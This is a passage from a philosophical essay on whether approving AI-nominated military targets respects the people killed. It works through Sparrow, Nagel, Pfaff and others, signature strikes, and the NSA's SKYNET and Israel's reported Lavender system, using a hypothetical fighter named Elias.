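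Sparrow finds the fourth step the hardest to defend. In a 2016 interview with Ethics & International Affairs, he described the basic idea of autonomous targeting as "the weapon system itself" determining who should live or die. But a robot that is not a moral agent might be just a tool. In that case the killer is the officer who releases it, and the relationship that matters is between her and the people she intends to kill. Sparrow doesn't think her ignorance of who they are rules out respect, since an officer who launches a cruise missile is usually just as ignorant. He replies that the more advocates of robotic weapons praise the machines' complex decisions, the harder it is to believe that the machines merely transmit a commander's intention. But he concedes that this reply rests on a disputed view of responsibility, and that some weapons now in development probably have no agency.

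Sparrow therefore has a second argument, which works even if the robot is only a tool. He argues that respectful treatment depends partly on convention. Nagel had noted that a punch is a fitting reply to an insult because in our culture a punch is itself an insult. Sparrow's example is mutilating corpses, which hurts nobody but is a war crime because it expresses contempt for the dead. He cites a survey that found strong public hostility to robots that are allowed to kill people, and interprets it as a shared conviction that sending a robot against someone treats him "like vermin". On this view, a commander who sends a robot does have a relationship with her victims, but a disrespectful one. Sparrow admits that this makes the case much weaker than critics of the weapons might like, though he thinks it is strong enough to support a treaty.

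The argument from convention doesn't automatically apply to AI-nominated targets. People who recoil from a killer robot may well be reassured by an officer who has to approve each name, so we can infer little about how they regard the officer from their hostility to the robot. If Sparrow's work bears on Elias's death, it does so mainly through the third step.

### From the weapon to the operation

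The fourth step of Sparrow's argument combines two complaints about autonomous weapons. The first is that nobody decides whether the victim should live or die, and the second is that nobody acknowledges what makes the victim a target. In Sparrow's terms, the human-approval claim is that the officer's approval of Elias blocks the argument because a human being made that decision. Approval always removes the first complaint, but it removes the second only if the officer has some idea of what makes Elias a target.

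With an autonomous weapon, the worry is whether the commander's intention reaches the victim through the machine. When an AI system only nominates the target, people carry out everything after the approval, so the officer's intention clearly reaches Elias. The doubt is whether the officer ever knew the reason for killing him. Sparrow defines an autonomous weapon partly by the uncertainty that remains, even when it works perfectly, about whom it will attack and why. An officer who sees a name on a screen knows whom the attack will target but may be no more certain why.

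Sparrow has since widened the subject from autonomous weapon systems to autonomous military operations, the term in the subtitle of his later essay, *Robots and Respect Revisited*. This matters for cases in which software might pick the people to attack, track them and recommend the bomb, while every weapon used is an ordinary bomb that a pilot releases by hand. A ban on autonomous weapons would not cover such an operation. The 2016 argument would still apply if nobody, from the analyst to the pilot, acknowledged what made a particular man a target. It would fail for any man if even one of the people responsible for the decision had acknowledged this about him.

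In Jacobin's *The Killer AI Robots Are Already Here* (2026), Sparrow also emphasises who picks the target. The New York Times had reported that a fully autonomous Russian drone killed three people in Ukraine that summer. Sparrow doubted that the drone was fully autonomous, because people had chosen gas cylinders as the target, chosen which service station to point it at, and fired it. He finds it hard to worry much about an anti-tank mine that can tell a tractor from an armoured vehicle, and easier to see a problem when people imagine a system like Anthropic's Claude choosing targets. By that standard, Elias's death is in one respect more troubling than the drone strike, because although the drone found its own way, people had picked its target, whereas software picked the target that an officer approved and a pilot flew to.

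### Pfaff's case for human approval

Anthony Pfaff, a retired US Army colonel who researches military ethics at the Army War College, defended the human-approval claim in *Respect for Persons and the Ethics of Autonomous Weapons*, published in The Strategy Bridge in 2019. He is sympathetic to the technology but takes Sparrow's argument seriously. Paul Scharre, who writes on autonomous weapons, had called the appeal to dignity "almost bizarre", arguing that no tradition gives enemies a right to a dignified death. Pfaff replies that the objection is about the respect moral agents owe one another, not how horrible the death is.

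Pfaff's version of the relationship is easier to satisfy than Nagel's. Nobody has to communicate, and the enemy need not know that anyone is about to attack him. The killer's reasons have to take into account the respect owed to that particular human being. In a note, Pfaff says that the person who decides must be able to identify the factors that would justify the harm, must understand that she is harming another person, and must consider reasons not to do it. He adds that an autonomous system could only ever consider reasons to harm. That seems wrong as it stands, since a program can lower a target's score as easily as raise it. He makes a better point about judges, who can discover during a trial that a factor nobody had listed beforehand matters. This leaves room for compassion and mercy.

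Pfaff then claims that, to the extent that humans still make the decision to kill, or act on the output of decision-support systems, "they maintain respect for the persons affected by those decisions". He partly takes this back in the next paragraph, where he writes that even with semi-autonomous weapons, the machine does some of the deciding, "mediating, if not breaking, the interpersonal relationship".

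The two statements are consistent only if we take "to the extent" literally, so that respect depends on how much of the decision the human makes. An officer who uses software to search reports, but makes up her own mind about the man they describe, still makes most of the decision. If the software has found the man, judged what he is and ranked him, she decides only whether to fire. On this reading, Pfaff does not support the claim that any human decision to fire is enough.

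Pfaff also argues that mediation is not a serious problem because an Islamic State fighter would have no idea whether a human or a machine process sent the bomb that struck him, so it hardly seems to matter which it was. But he had already said that the relationship doesn't depend on what the enemy is aware of. If respect doesn't require awareness, the fighter's ignorance can't show that respect was unimportant. Pfaff does not extend his argument to civilians, and thinks it seems wrong to leave their lives to a machine even when its judgment is correct.

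The other argument comes from the political philosopher Arthur Applbaum, who holds that if a general principle sometimes benefits a person and never disadvantages him, someone who follows it can be said to act for that person's sake. Pfaff infers that if AI makes targeting more precise, and spares people whom soldiers would otherwise kill out of rage or fatigue, then using it shows respect for everyone it might affect, even where using the machine has broken the personal relationship.

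This works best for civilians, and only while the army attacks the same targets as before. It doesn't work for Elias, whose risk of death goes up as the army gets better at finding fighters. The condition also doesn't seem to hold in Gaza, if the officers who spoke to Yuval Abraham are right. By their account, Lavender marked some civilians whom nobody would otherwise have looked for, so the system made these men worse off.

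### Three officers and Elias

The following versions of the case differ only in what the officer who approves the strike knows about Elias.

Suppose Elias's entry includes a patrol's report that he buries mines on a supply road, and the officer approves the strike for that reason. She can read that line in a few seconds, so the length of her review does not by itself settle whether she recognised him. She directs her hostility at what makes him dangerous, as Nagel requires, and acknowledges what makes him a target, as Sparrow requires. She could tell Elias that he is mining the road her soldiers drive on, which is the same kind of reason as "It's either you or me". The report could also have given her a reason to refuse, for instance if it had described someone else. The software's role was like that of an anonymous tip that leads a detective to investigate a suspect. On recognition, at least,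 the human-approval claim looks right about this officer.

Showing the officer how the software computed Elias's score would not by itself put her in this position. An army may not kill him for the habits behind the score, such as changing phones. She could read a complete breakdown and learn why the program listed him, but she would still have to conclude for herself that he fights for the group. If she does, she acknowledges him as a fighter on indirect evidence. How good that evidence has to be is a separate question. If she only confirms that the items add up to 84, she has checked the program's arithmetic but has not judged whether he is a fighter.

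If she knows only that the system marked him, she can reasonably reply that the mark means he belongs to the armed group, and that belonging to it in a fighting role makes him a lawful target. A soldier who fires at a man in enemy uniform may know no more about him. Sparrow never says how detailed the killer's acknowledgment must be, and "he is one of their fighters" may be detailed enough.

She has trouble with the other half of his third step, which requires her to grant that this man might have had a right against attack. She can grant that some marked men are civilians, and she may even know roughly how many from a sample check. But she sees no evidence about whether Elias is one of the errors, and she would have approved any other name with the same mark. The soldier looking at a uniform is better placed, because he can also see a medic's armband or a man too badly wounded to fight.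 She could tell Elias only that he scored above the threshold. That resembles what Nagel calls an administrative justification, the kind a benevolent bureaucrat gives, and it would be the same for everyone on the list.

An officer who checks only that the target is a man, as Abraham's sources said they did, does slightly better. She still approves Elias because of the mark, but she could refuse if the target turned out to be a woman. Yet this check has very little to do with him. Nagel wrote that the threat from an army does not consist "merely in the fact that they are men". He meant human beings, but the remark is just as true of males. She is using Elias's sex to test the list for one known fault, and he happens to be the entry she is checking.

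A sceptic will point out that Elias dies at the same minute from the same bomb whichever officer approves the strike. If recognition made no difference to him, it is hard to see how he could complain that it was missing. Part of the answer is that recognition does make a difference over many cases. Suppose Elias had given his phone to his brother. The officer who relies on the patrol's report might notice that the man using the phone is not the man in the report, while the officer who listens for a male voice would hear one and approve a strike on the brother. But this defends recognition as a means to accuracy, which a utilitarian can accept without agreeing that Elias, a real fighter, was wronged. To conclude that he was, one has to agree with Nagel that a person can be owed a certain kind of reason, whatever the result. People who don't already believe this will find little in Nagel or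 Sparrow to persuade them.

### Can someone else do the acknowledging?

Armies divide their work, so the officer who approves a strike is rarely the one who knows most about the target. Perhaps she herself does not have to acknowledge anything about Elias, as long as someone else does so, or has already done so, on her behalf.

One way is for a commander to delegate in advance, ordering attacks on everyone who lays mines for the group and leaving others to find them. If analysts look into Elias and conclude that he lays mines, they acknowledge him, and the commander has only assigned that task. If a program does the finding, nobody below the commander acknowledges him, and her general thought about minelayers has to be enough for each of them. It may be enough, since Sparrow allows that an officer can respect people whose identity she doesn't know. But then the same thought would also be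 enough when she sends out an autonomous weapon to hunt minelayers, and approving names one at a time would add nothing to recognition.

Some philosophers would accept that. Wood's *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems* (2026), listed in the philosophy directory PhilPeople, defends the view that armies can permissibly use systems that select and attack targets without human input at the time. An army that relies on the human-approval claim can't accept this view so easily, because it cites that approval as what distinguishes its practice from killing by machine.

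The officer might instead inherit acknowledgment from an earlier analyst. Suppose an analyst followed Elias for weeks before the list reached her. People rely on one another's word for most of what they know, and there is no reason an officer should have to watch a man bury mines before attacking him for it. But she needs the analyst's reason along with the name. If the entry includes the words "lays mines on the supply road", she can adopt that reason as her own. If it includes only "approved", she knows that the analyst had some reason, which is better than nothing, but she can't tell whether it still holds.

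It is harder for a commander to inherit analysts' recognition of a target when the analysts belong to another army. An article on The Cove, an Australian Army forum for professional discussion, describes a commander who has ninety seconds to decide on AI-derived target recommendations that she "neither built nor reviewed, and cannot fully audit", and who must answer for them. The article argues that a coalition partner sets its own targeting standard, while an Australian commander answers to Australian law. The same point applies to recognition. If the partner's analysts counted a man as a fighter for a reason that her own army would reject, such as a clerical job in a ministry that the enemy runs, she would inherit their acknowledgment of the wrong feature.

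When a learning program produced the list, the officer may have no human judgment about Elias to rely on. Analysts chose the known members whose records trained the program, but they never considered Elias. An officer who relies on the mark is relying on a judgment about other men and a calculation that Elias resembles them.

The remaining possibility is that the army as a whole acknowledges Elias. Philosophers do treat institutions as agents. Erskine (2024), in *AI and the future of IR*, distinguishes the moral agency of individual humans from that of institutions and from whatever agency machines may have. If an army can have reasons and act on them, it might recognise Elias even though no single member does, just as a company can know its own accounts when no employee has seen all of them.

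Nagel gives some reason to doubt this. He allows that surgery can be respectful even though the surgeon cuts into an unconscious body, because the operation is part of a larger treatment that a doctor can offer the patient face to face. He says hostile treatment does not get its interpersonal meaning from a wider context in this way. A patient can consent to a hospital's procedures and benefit from them, but Elias can do neither with the army's, so it is hard to see how those procedures could make up for the lack of anyone with an attitude toward him.

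Some military thinkers would move human involvement up the hierarchy. Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) argue in *Meaningful Human Command* that "meaningful human control", the popular standard for responsible use of such systems, falls short in military settings, and they propose meaningful human command instead. Even if this helps assign responsibility, it would not settle whether anyone recognized the enemy as a person. A commander who set up the process that led to a strike can be answerable for it without having heard about it, but she can't have acknowledged anything about a man she never heard of.

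Even someone who rejects Nagel's doubt would have to say when an army counts as acknowledging what one of its members knows. Having the information somewhere in its files can't be enough. The analyst's note about the school site at Minab was reportedly in the files, so in some sense the American military knew, but the knowledge didn't influence the decision. The same could be true of a lawful strike on the right man. The patrol's report about the mines might sit in one database while the officer works from another that shows her only the 84. The army would then have had a reason to kill Elias based on something he had done, but nobody would have acted on that reason.

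## Would artillery and cruise missiles fail the same test?

Elias might instead have been killed by an artillery crew that learned the armed group was using his house, received the coordinates and fired. The gunners would never have seen him, and no one in the army would have heard of him. Most people would call this ordinary war. If the officer who approved his entry in twenty seconds failed to treat him as a person, it is hard to see how the gunners would have done any better.

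The comparison with artillery and cruise missiles is the main reply to the dignity objection. Philosophers developed it with autonomous weapons in mind.

1. If soldiers wrong an enemy fighter whenever they kill him without engaging him as a person, then soldiers who fire artillery and cruise missiles or lay mines routinely wrong the fighters they kill.
2. Soldiers who use these weapons lawfully do not routinely wrong the fighters they kill.
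3. Killing a fighter without engaging him as a person is therefore not in itself a wrong to him.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so a defender of the objection has to reject one of the first two steps.

### What robots share with older weapons

Jenkins and Purves (2016), in *Robots and Respect: A Response to Robert Sparrow*, argue that Sparrow's distinction between autonomous weapons and accepted ones is "illusory" because accepted weapons share the features that seem to set autonomous weapons apart. A missile officer who launches at distant coordinates doesn't know who is there, just as a commander doesn't know whom an autonomous weapon will kill. There may not yet be any fact about whom the autonomous weapon will kill, and nobody can say in advance who will step on a mine either. None of the three, the commander, the missile officer or the soldier who laid the mine, has a personal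 relationship with the people killed.

Sparrow had raised the same comparison himself, and added that it might make people less comfortable with the older weapons rather than more comfortable with robots. Machine choice is also not entirely new. In *Killer Robots* (2007) he pointed out that cruise missiles and torpedoes had long had a very limited ability to choose how they approached a target. He later told *Ethics & International Affairs* that some cruise missiles can, to a limited extent, determine which target on a list they will hit.

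Sparrow's rejoinder to Jenkins and Purves, *Robots as "Evil Means"?* (2016), defends the idea that some weapons are evil in themselves. He thinks the usual explanations for this fail, because mines in a fenced and marked field can spare civilians and permitted weapons also cause terrible suffering. He suggests instead that these weapons are evil because using them fails to acknowledge the humanity of the people they kill. Critics ask why that failure should be unique to machines.

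Ariadna Pop, a Swiss diplomat with a doctorate in philosophy, could not find an answer in her 2018 ICRC blog post, which compared Griffin's and Tasioulas's accounts of dignity. If dignity rests on our capacity to make our own choices, she argues, then any weapon that kills people against their will is incompatible with it. If it rests instead on the high rank of human beings in the order of things, then being killed by something lower could be an affront, but so could being killed by a virus.

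Sharkey (2019), in *Autonomous weapons systems, killer robots and human dignity*, identifies three possible positions: that all killing in war violates dignity, that only killing with weapons that cause extreme suffering or humiliation does, or that there is something special about a killer that cannot understand the value of a life. She concludes that autonomous weapons violate dignity but "are not unique in this respect". She still wants a ban, mainly because machines cannot reliably tell civilians from fighters.

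In *The Awkwardness of the Dignity Objection to Autonomous Weapons*, published in The Strategy Bridge, the military ethicist Deane-Peter Baker finds "strong assertions" but no convincing account of the violation. He adds that armies will probably prefer weapons that can switch between autonomous and remote control, and an outsider who sees such a weapon kill someone will not know which mode it was in. Baker grants that a hidden violation is still a violation, as when nobody catches a peeping Tom, but he thinks it an awkward basis for rules about war. Any violation is even harder to detect when an AI system nominates the target, because the ruins of Elias's house look the same whether the officer read a report about him or glanced at his photograph. This makes a rule based on the objection hard to enforce, but it is no reason to think the objection false.

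Haiden tests four versions of the dignity argument and finds that none shows that dignity is necessarily violated. In the version closest to Sparrow's, sending a machine expresses disrespect. Haiden compares this to a newspaper that sends a critic with no appreciation of music to review a pianist. The pianist has some reason to feel slighted, but he might also be glad of a review by someone so widely read. Haiden infers that what the act signals depends on which aspect of it we focus on. He also mentions but sets aside the political scientist Michael Horowitz's point that most deaths in war may be just as undignified. Paul Scharre similarly doubts that soldiers ever owed their enemies a dignified death.

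An army that relies on the human-approval claim should be careful with the artillery argument. If recognition is unnecessary when artillery kills, it is also unnecessary when an autonomous weapon does, and the army could let the alert about Elias's phone release the bomb without anyone's approval. The army can offer the two defences as alternatives, but it cannot consistently say both that a human decision secures the victim's dignity and that his dignity never required one.

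### A contract between soldiers

Jenkins and Purves themselves later found a difference. *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, which they wrote with Skerker, starts from the idea that killing someone ordinarily violates his right not to be attacked. On this account, a volunteer who enlists gives up that right against enemy soldiers who follow the rules, and gains a matching permission to attack them. Soldiers don't sign such an agreement, but we can treat them as having agreed because the arrangement lets each side protect its own people.

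The argument against machines depends on who can receive such a permission. A person can give up a right only in favour of someone who can bear duties in return. Bearing duties requires the ability to weigh moral reasons and to grasp what a life is worth to the person living it. A sophisticated machine might follow the rules of war perfectly without understanding them as moral rules. Soldiers have therefore not given machines permission to target them, and an officer cannot pass her own permission on to a machine. In the paper's analogy, an accountant may look at a client's documents but may not send them to another firm for assessment. On this view, every killing by such a weapon wrongs the victim, however accurate the weapon is.

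The submarine officer who fires a missile passes this test. He makes the targeting decision himself and can grapple with how serious it is, even though he never sees the result. He doesn't need to know anything about his victims' lives, only that they are human beings who matter as much as he does. Skerker and colleagues base the test on his capacity to act for moral reasons, whether or not he exercises it. Unlike Sparrow, they take respect in Nagel's sense to depend on why the attacker targets someone. Attacking a man for becoming a combatant respects him, while attacking him for his ethnicity or his presence in an area does not. They think a good enough machine could abide by that distinction.

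If they are right, the human-approval claim looks strong. The officer who approves Elias as a target can bear duties, so she holds the permission that a machine lacks, whether she spends an hour on him or twenty seconds. But Skerker and colleagues contrast a person who targets someone with a weapon that does so "on its own", and here software picked Elias out of a whole district and the officer authorised the result. If an accountant lets a program prepare a client's tax return and signs it unread, we would hesitate to say that she assessed the client's finances. Whether the officer targeted Elias depends on whether targeting means choosing a person or authorising an attack on one.

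The contract may not include Elias anyway. It covers regular soldiers and insurgents who wear uniforms and carry their arms openly, and he does neither. Any permission to kill him would then have to come from his laying mines, and it is hard to see how the officer could rely on that without knowing about it. The contract is meant to explain why so many people find killer robots repugnant, and it is not expected to convince those who reject it. One author admits to feeling no more averse to death by robot than to death by terrorist.

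### A name without a reason

Defenders of the dignity objection who do not accept the contract can still challenge the second step of the comparison by arguing that some old weapons are suspect too. Most states have renounced anti-personnel mines by treaty, though mainly because of the civilians they maim. In *Crimes of Dispassion*, Renic and Schwarz (2023) revive an older worry that systematic, dispassionate killing leads to more violence, and in a passage quoted by Haiden they locate the wrong in the "moral character of the targeting process". A bombing campaign with human crews could have the same fault. But if all long-range killing wrongs its victims, there is no special reason to worry about software, and the objection comes close to pacifism. Baker thinks attempts to base the ethics of war on exquisite ideals usually end there.

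Defenders do not have to condemn artillery, because the first step is doubtful as well. Nagel's principle concerns what an attacker directs her hostility at, and a gunner can satisfy it without knowing anyone's name. If a mortar team in a line of trees is shelling her unit, she has a reason to fire that is about the people in the trees, and she could state that reason to any of them. By contrast, the officer who knows only that the system marked Elias has his name, photograph and address but no independent reason to think he is a fighter.

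| Who attacks | Knows who the victims are? | Reason for attacking them | Time to learn more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gunner answering a mortar | No | They are firing on her unit | Minutes at most |
| Missile officer striking a naval base | No | They serve there, if the data is current | Often days |
| Soldier laying an anti-personnel mine | No | They happened to step there | None once he has left |
| Officer with the patrol's report | Yes | Elias mines the supply road | Hours |
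| Officer with only the score | Yes | The system marked him | Hours |

The comparison with old weapons is therefore a successful reply to anyone who says that a killer must know who the victim is, but a much weaker one to anyone who says that a killer must have a reason that concerns the victim. The gunner meets that second standard better than the officer with the score does. The mine does badly on it, which fits the unease that Sparrow noticed.

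Another answer distinguishes shelling a position from choosing a named individual. A shell hits whoever is there, while a list singles out particular people and lets the army follow them home. If gunners shell the depot while Elias is visiting, he dies because he was there, and he could have stayed away. If he is on the list, staying away tonight won't save him, and the explanation of why the army chose him has to be about him.

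Singling people out does not by itself make AI-nominated killing worse than artillery. A sniper also singles people out, and he comes closer than a gunner does to the encounter Nagel describes. Naming a target can also spare neighbours whom shelling would have killed. In Gaza, if Yuval Abraham's sources are right, much of that benefit was lost because the bomb often brought down the whole building. Such a strike targets one man by name, but his family is no more singled out than the victims of shelling are.

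AI-nominated killing does look worse than artillery if picking someone out raises what the attacker owes him, and there are two reasons to think it does. First, the attacker can have more opportunity to investigate. A gunner under fire cannot investigate the people firing at her, but the officer who approved Elias as a target had his name, his address and several hours. The legal duty to verify targets already grows with the time and information available. Second, putting a man on a list of fighters makes a claim about him that could be false, while shelling a line of trees makes no such claim about any particular man. Similarly, a city can close a street to everyone without examining each resident, but if it bans one resident, we expect it to have evidence about her.

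One objection is that an army could escape the extra duty by not finding out who anyone is. The rule of distinction would still stop it from simply shelling the district, but it might choose to know less about the targets it may lawfully attack. The best reply is that the duty depends on what the army could readily have found out, not on what it did find out.

Under that reply, the same duty applies to some missile strikes. The school at Minab was on a list of fixed sites, which reviewers normally have a day or two to check again before a strike. The important distinction is then between attacks that soldiers must make in haste and attacks that leave time to look. Approving targets from a list usually leaves time, because somebody has to draw up the list before the attack.

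### Fewer wrongful deaths as a form of respect

Supporters of autonomous weapons can also argue for them without denying that recognition matters. Jenkins and Purves suggest that if an army is permitted to send soldiers to do something, but expects autonomous weapons to kill fewer civilians, sending the weapons fits an intuitive understanding of respect. Nagel condemned attempts to defeat an army by attacking the lives of its civilians, and a more accurate weapon does less harm to those lives. Jenkins and Purves also cite an argument that states exploit soldiers by loading moral responsibility onto them, a burden that machines might relieve. Having an officer approve a target list made by software does not relieve that burden, because the officer keeps the responsibility while the software does much of the choosing.

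In *The Fetishization of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2025), the international lawyer Kevin Jon Heller makes the argument from consequences without appealing to respect. He holds that a state may use an autonomous weapon in a given situation only if it shows that the weapon can comply with the law of war at least as well as human soldiers. He thinks weapons may meet this standard in the air and at sea in the near future, but perhaps never in close fighting in cities. Critics replied that the training data will be poor and that no test can reproduce a battlefield. Heller answers that soldiers have the same problem, because no exercise can expose them to a realistic fear of death. He says he will happily join the campaign against killer robots if machines cannot outperform soldiers, but if they can, he doesn't see what moral objection would remain.

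Heller is confident because he thinks the law's main distinctions generally depend on visible signs, such as a uniform or raised hands. Elias shows no such sign. Heller accepts that deciding whether a civilian is taking part in hostilities sometimes requires human judgment, and Lavender was reportedly used to decide something very close to this for thousands of men. His argument is therefore weakest against enemies who don't wear uniforms, which is also when an army has the most reason to use scoring software.

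Heller's test also compares two ways of fighting in the same situation, whereas nomination software can change how many attacks an army makes. Suppose 20% of the people an army attacks as fighters are not fighters, and software cuts that error rate to 10% but raises the number of people attacked from 100 to 1,000. The number attacked by mistake then rises from 20 to 100. It falls only if the error rate shrinks by a larger factor than the number of people attacked grows. A former Israeli chief of staff described a change from 50 nominations a year to 100 a day, a 730-fold increase. Not every nomination leads to an attack, but even if the army acted on all the old nominations and only a tenth of the new ones, its error rate would have to fall 73-fold to keep the number of people attacked by mistake from rising.

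Applbaum's condition that nobody be made worse off, which Pfaff adopts, separates acceptable uses of targeting software from unacceptable ones. Software that removes doubtful names from an existing list, as the changes to Maven after Minab do, can meet the condition, but software that adds names, as Lavender reportedly did, fails it.

Sparrow has two objections to the argument from fewer deaths. He says an army cannot excuse negligently killing two civilians for every ten fighters by pointing out that other armies kill three. He also rejects the argument that civilians in Pakistan's tribal areas consented to drone strikes because they preferred them to operations by the Pakistani army. People who must choose between two threats to their lives, he argues, have not freely agreed to either. Both points are fair, but neither gives an army a reason to choose the method that kills more civilians.

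Leonard Kahn (2022) goes further in *Lethal autonomous weapon systems and respect for human dignity*. He imagines an officer who must take a position. The only soldiers available would probably attack civilians, but the officer could send accurate autonomous weapons instead. Kahn grants for the sake of argument that sending machines expresses contempt for the enemy's soldiers. He ranks this far below the failure to protect civilians, which he regards as a violation of their "basic" dignity, so he concludes that dignity itself can require the officer to use the machines. He admits to stating this ranking "rather dogmatically". Even if we accept it, it gives the officer a good enough reason to show contempt but does not remove the contempt.

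The argument from fewer deaths is strong when applied to civilians. An army that could spare them but refused, out of regard for enemy fighters' dignity, would have a lot to justify. But Elias is a fighter, so his death does not count as a mistake, and greater accuracy would not have prevented it. If the army owed him recognition, saving other people may outweigh that obligation, but it does not show that the obligation never existed.

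Saving others could outweigh the duty to recognise a target as a person only if the two conflicted, and with AI-nominated targets they often don't. The army can let software search for fighters and still have an officer read why each man is on the list. Even for a list as long as Lavender's, a hundred reviewers could have spent a few minutes on each name without much delay. Better accuracy might justify using the software, but it would justify approving each target in twenty seconds only if a longer review led to more deaths.

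## Is a person picked out by a score treated as a person?

A longer review helps only if the officer has information about the man besides his score. If she has only the score, she may be treating him as nothing more than a match with a profile, which the dignity objection forbids. Armies killed people on this kind of evidence long before Israel reportedly did so in Gaza. In the drone campaigns after the attacks of 11 September 2001, American officials went from killing men they had identified to killing men whose behaviour fitted a pattern, while intelligence staff tested ways of ranking a whole population by computer.

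### Names and patterns

Common Dreams (2012) recounted a New York Times report from that year that President Obama personally went through a "kill list" and read the suspects' biographies, which officials called "baseball cards". According to a glossary of drone-war terms from The Intercept, the cards showed data about a person, his relationships and his daily habits. So even when the president considered a man by name, he was working from a summary. Lawyers call an attack on a known individual a personality strike, such as the one that killed the American-born preacher Anwar al-Awlaki in Yemen in 2011.

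A signature strike is an attack on unidentified people because their behaviour fits a pattern linked with fighters. Heller (2013) wrote in *One Hell of a Killing Machine* that the vast majority of American drone attacks had been signature strikes. In a lecture summarized by the UCLA International Institute (2013), he went through some of the fourteen or more signatures that the United States reportedly used. For each, he asked whether the signature, if true, would make the person a lawful target, and whether the attackers had enough evidence that it was true.

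Heller accepted attacks on unknown people who are transporting weapons and on known al-Qaeda compounds in military use. He rejected attacks on men of military age in an area of known terrorist activity, on people who "consort" with militants, and on armed men travelling by truck through territory that al-Qaeda controls. He accepted attacks for "facilitating terrorist activity" in some cases, such as bringing fighters ammunition during a battle, but not for giving them food or lodging.

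Heller was writing about law, but his sorting is useful for dignity too. A man delivering weapons to fighters is a target because of what he is doing. The attacker doesn't know his name, but her reason for attacking is about him, just as the gunner's reason for firing back was about the mortar team. Being a man of twenty-five in a certain valley is something he shares with many of his neighbours, and it gives nobody a reason to kill him. The objectionable signatures rely on facts like this, which are only loosely connected with fighting.

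Officials seem to have used some very loose criteria. Common Dreams (2012) reported that State Department staff complained that the CIA apparently took any group of "three guys doing jumping jacks" for a terrorist training camp. The Times also wrote that the administration counted all men of military age in a strike zone as combatants unless intelligence proved them innocent after their deaths. In Opinio Juris' *Signature Strikes* (2012), Heller compared this to the words of William Calley, the lieutenant whose orders led to the My Lai massacre, who wanted somebody to prove that the villagers were not Viet Cong. The comparison is a little unfair, because the American rule was for counting the dead, not choosing targets. A reader of the post supplied a closer parallel from the memoirs of Colin Powell, later secretary of state. Powell wrote that helicopter pilots in Vietnam who saw a suspicious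 man would fire in front of him, and if he moved, they took this as hostile intent and fired at him.

The law professor Rosa Brooks told the Senate Judiciary Committee (2013) that signature strikes themselves worried her less than the secrecy of the criteria and the evidence. Secrecy makes individual cases hard to judge. For example, a drone killed a man called Salem in Yemen in 2012, a few days after he had preached against al-Qaeda, and E-International Relations' *Death by Data* can only describe the attack as a likely signature strike.

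The practice has returned in American attacks on boats suspected of carrying drugs. Representative Sara Jacobs told The Intercept (2025) that Pentagon officials had said they "do not need to positively identify" the people on board. Briefers also spoke of a "target signature", according to a CNN report carried by KRDO. But the Pentagon's press secretary, in remarks quoted by The Intercept (2025), said intelligence had confirmed that every person hit was a "narcoterrorist". Both statements can be true only if officials can tell from a pattern that someone is a narcoterrorist without knowing his identity. The Intercept (2026) reported that a senior officer later told lawmakers that some of the people killed on a boat that left Venezuela on 1 September 2025 may have been victims of human trafficking, who would have fitted the pattern just as smugglers would.

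### Phones in place of people

The Intercept explains that most American drone strikes were aimed at phones because the SIM card gives away the phone's location. When a strike or raid neutralized the target's phone, operators called it a "touchdown". Analysts used the word "selector" for a phone number or similar identifier, and eventually for its owner. An intelligence source quoted in *Crimes of Dispassion* said that after following someone for long enough "you don't even refer to them by their actual name".

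In September 2010 the NATO-led force in Afghanistan announced that it had killed Muhammad Amin, a senior Taliban figure. According to CorpWatch's *Drone, Inc*, the force had in fact killed Zabet Amanullah, a well-known local man travelling in the convoy of his nephew, a parliamentary candidate. A detainee had given interrogators a phone number that he said was Amin's. Analysts mapped the calls from that phone and found that its user was in touch with some of the most important people in the province. They took this as support for the identification, though a prominent man in politics would be expected to have such contacts. The former BBC reporter Kate Clark, who knew Amanullah, says the military told her that it had done no background checks on either man.

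No learning program was involved in Amanullah's death. People misread the pattern because they never looked at anything else.

### SKYNET

The Intercept's *SKYNET* (2015) reproduces twenty slides from June 2012 about a programme of the National Security Agency (NSA), the American electronic surveillance agency. NSA staff had the phones of a handful of couriers for al-Qaeda's leadership and wanted to find other people who used their phones similarly. They searched the metadata (records of contacts, times and places, without the content of calls) of about 55 million phones in Pakistan. They deliberately did not follow chains of calls outward from known suspects, so a person could score highly without having spoken to one.

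The programme used 80 features of phone use and travel. The simplest version compared each phone with the average of the known couriers, and had to mark 20% of the other phones to catch half the couriers. A "random forest", which combines the results of many decision trees built on different parts of the data, needed to mark only 0.18%. Staff then added more training examples by searching intelligence reports for the word "courier" and keeping mobile numbers with "interesting" travel patterns. That cut the rate to 0.008%.

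Across 55 million phones, even these small false-alarm rates would wrongly mark thousands of people. The 0.18% rate comes to nearly 99,000, the figure given in The Hacker News' *NSA's Top-Secret SKYNET May Be Killing Thousands of Innocent Civilians With Drones* (2016), and the better rate comes to 4,400. If 1,000 of the phones belonged to couriers, which is a guess, the better version would find 500 of them and mark 4,400 other people. About 90% of the people it marked would not be couriers.

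The test was also weak because it relied on only seven known couriers. The staff left each one out in turn, trained the program on the rest and checked whether it could find the missing one. With seven cases, a measured success rate of one half is compatible with a true rate between about 20% and 80%. Patrick Ball, a statistician who directs research at the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, raised the problem of small numbers with Ars Technica and added that the results would be "ridiculously optimistic" if the agency had tested the program on the records it learned from. Leaving out each courier partly avoids this second problem, but it is unclear from the slides whether the ordinary phones in the test were also new to the program. CorpWatch also criticizes the staff's assumption that none of the 100,000 randomly chosen phones in the training data belonged to a terrorist, since any that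 did would have trained the program to ignore people like their owners.

When staff ran the program on all 55 million phones, the agency was already monitoring 21 of the top 500, which the staff took as a sign that they were on the right track. The highest-scoring phone among those that had travelled to both Peshawar and Lahore probably belonged to Ahmed Zaidan, Al Jazeera's bureau chief in Islamabad. Zaidan had interviewed Osama bin Laden and received al-Qaeda's tapes for broadcast. He asked afterwards whether he was supposed to have only the phone numbers of garbage collectors. The program may have measured his behaviour quite accurately, but he travelled like a courier because he was a reporter.

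Nobody has shown that a SKYNET score led to a killing, despite the headlines. Just Security's *How Should International Law Deal With Doubt in the Era of Drones* argues that such tools were more likely one source among several for human analysts, and sees no reason for the law to treat them differently from an informant, who can also be wrong. That seems right when a score is used as a tip. The FBI found that some phone numbers at the centre of suspicious networks in an earlier NSA programme belonged to takeaway restaurants, and its director estimated that 99% of the tips led nowhere. Agents can reasonably investigate tips of that quality, but an army can't justify bombing houses on them.

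### How a score becomes a list

SKYNET searched for a rare kind of person, while Lavender reportedly scored most of Gaza's residents to pick out tens of thousands of them. Both follow much the same steps, and a simplified program for Elias's district shows how those steps fit together.

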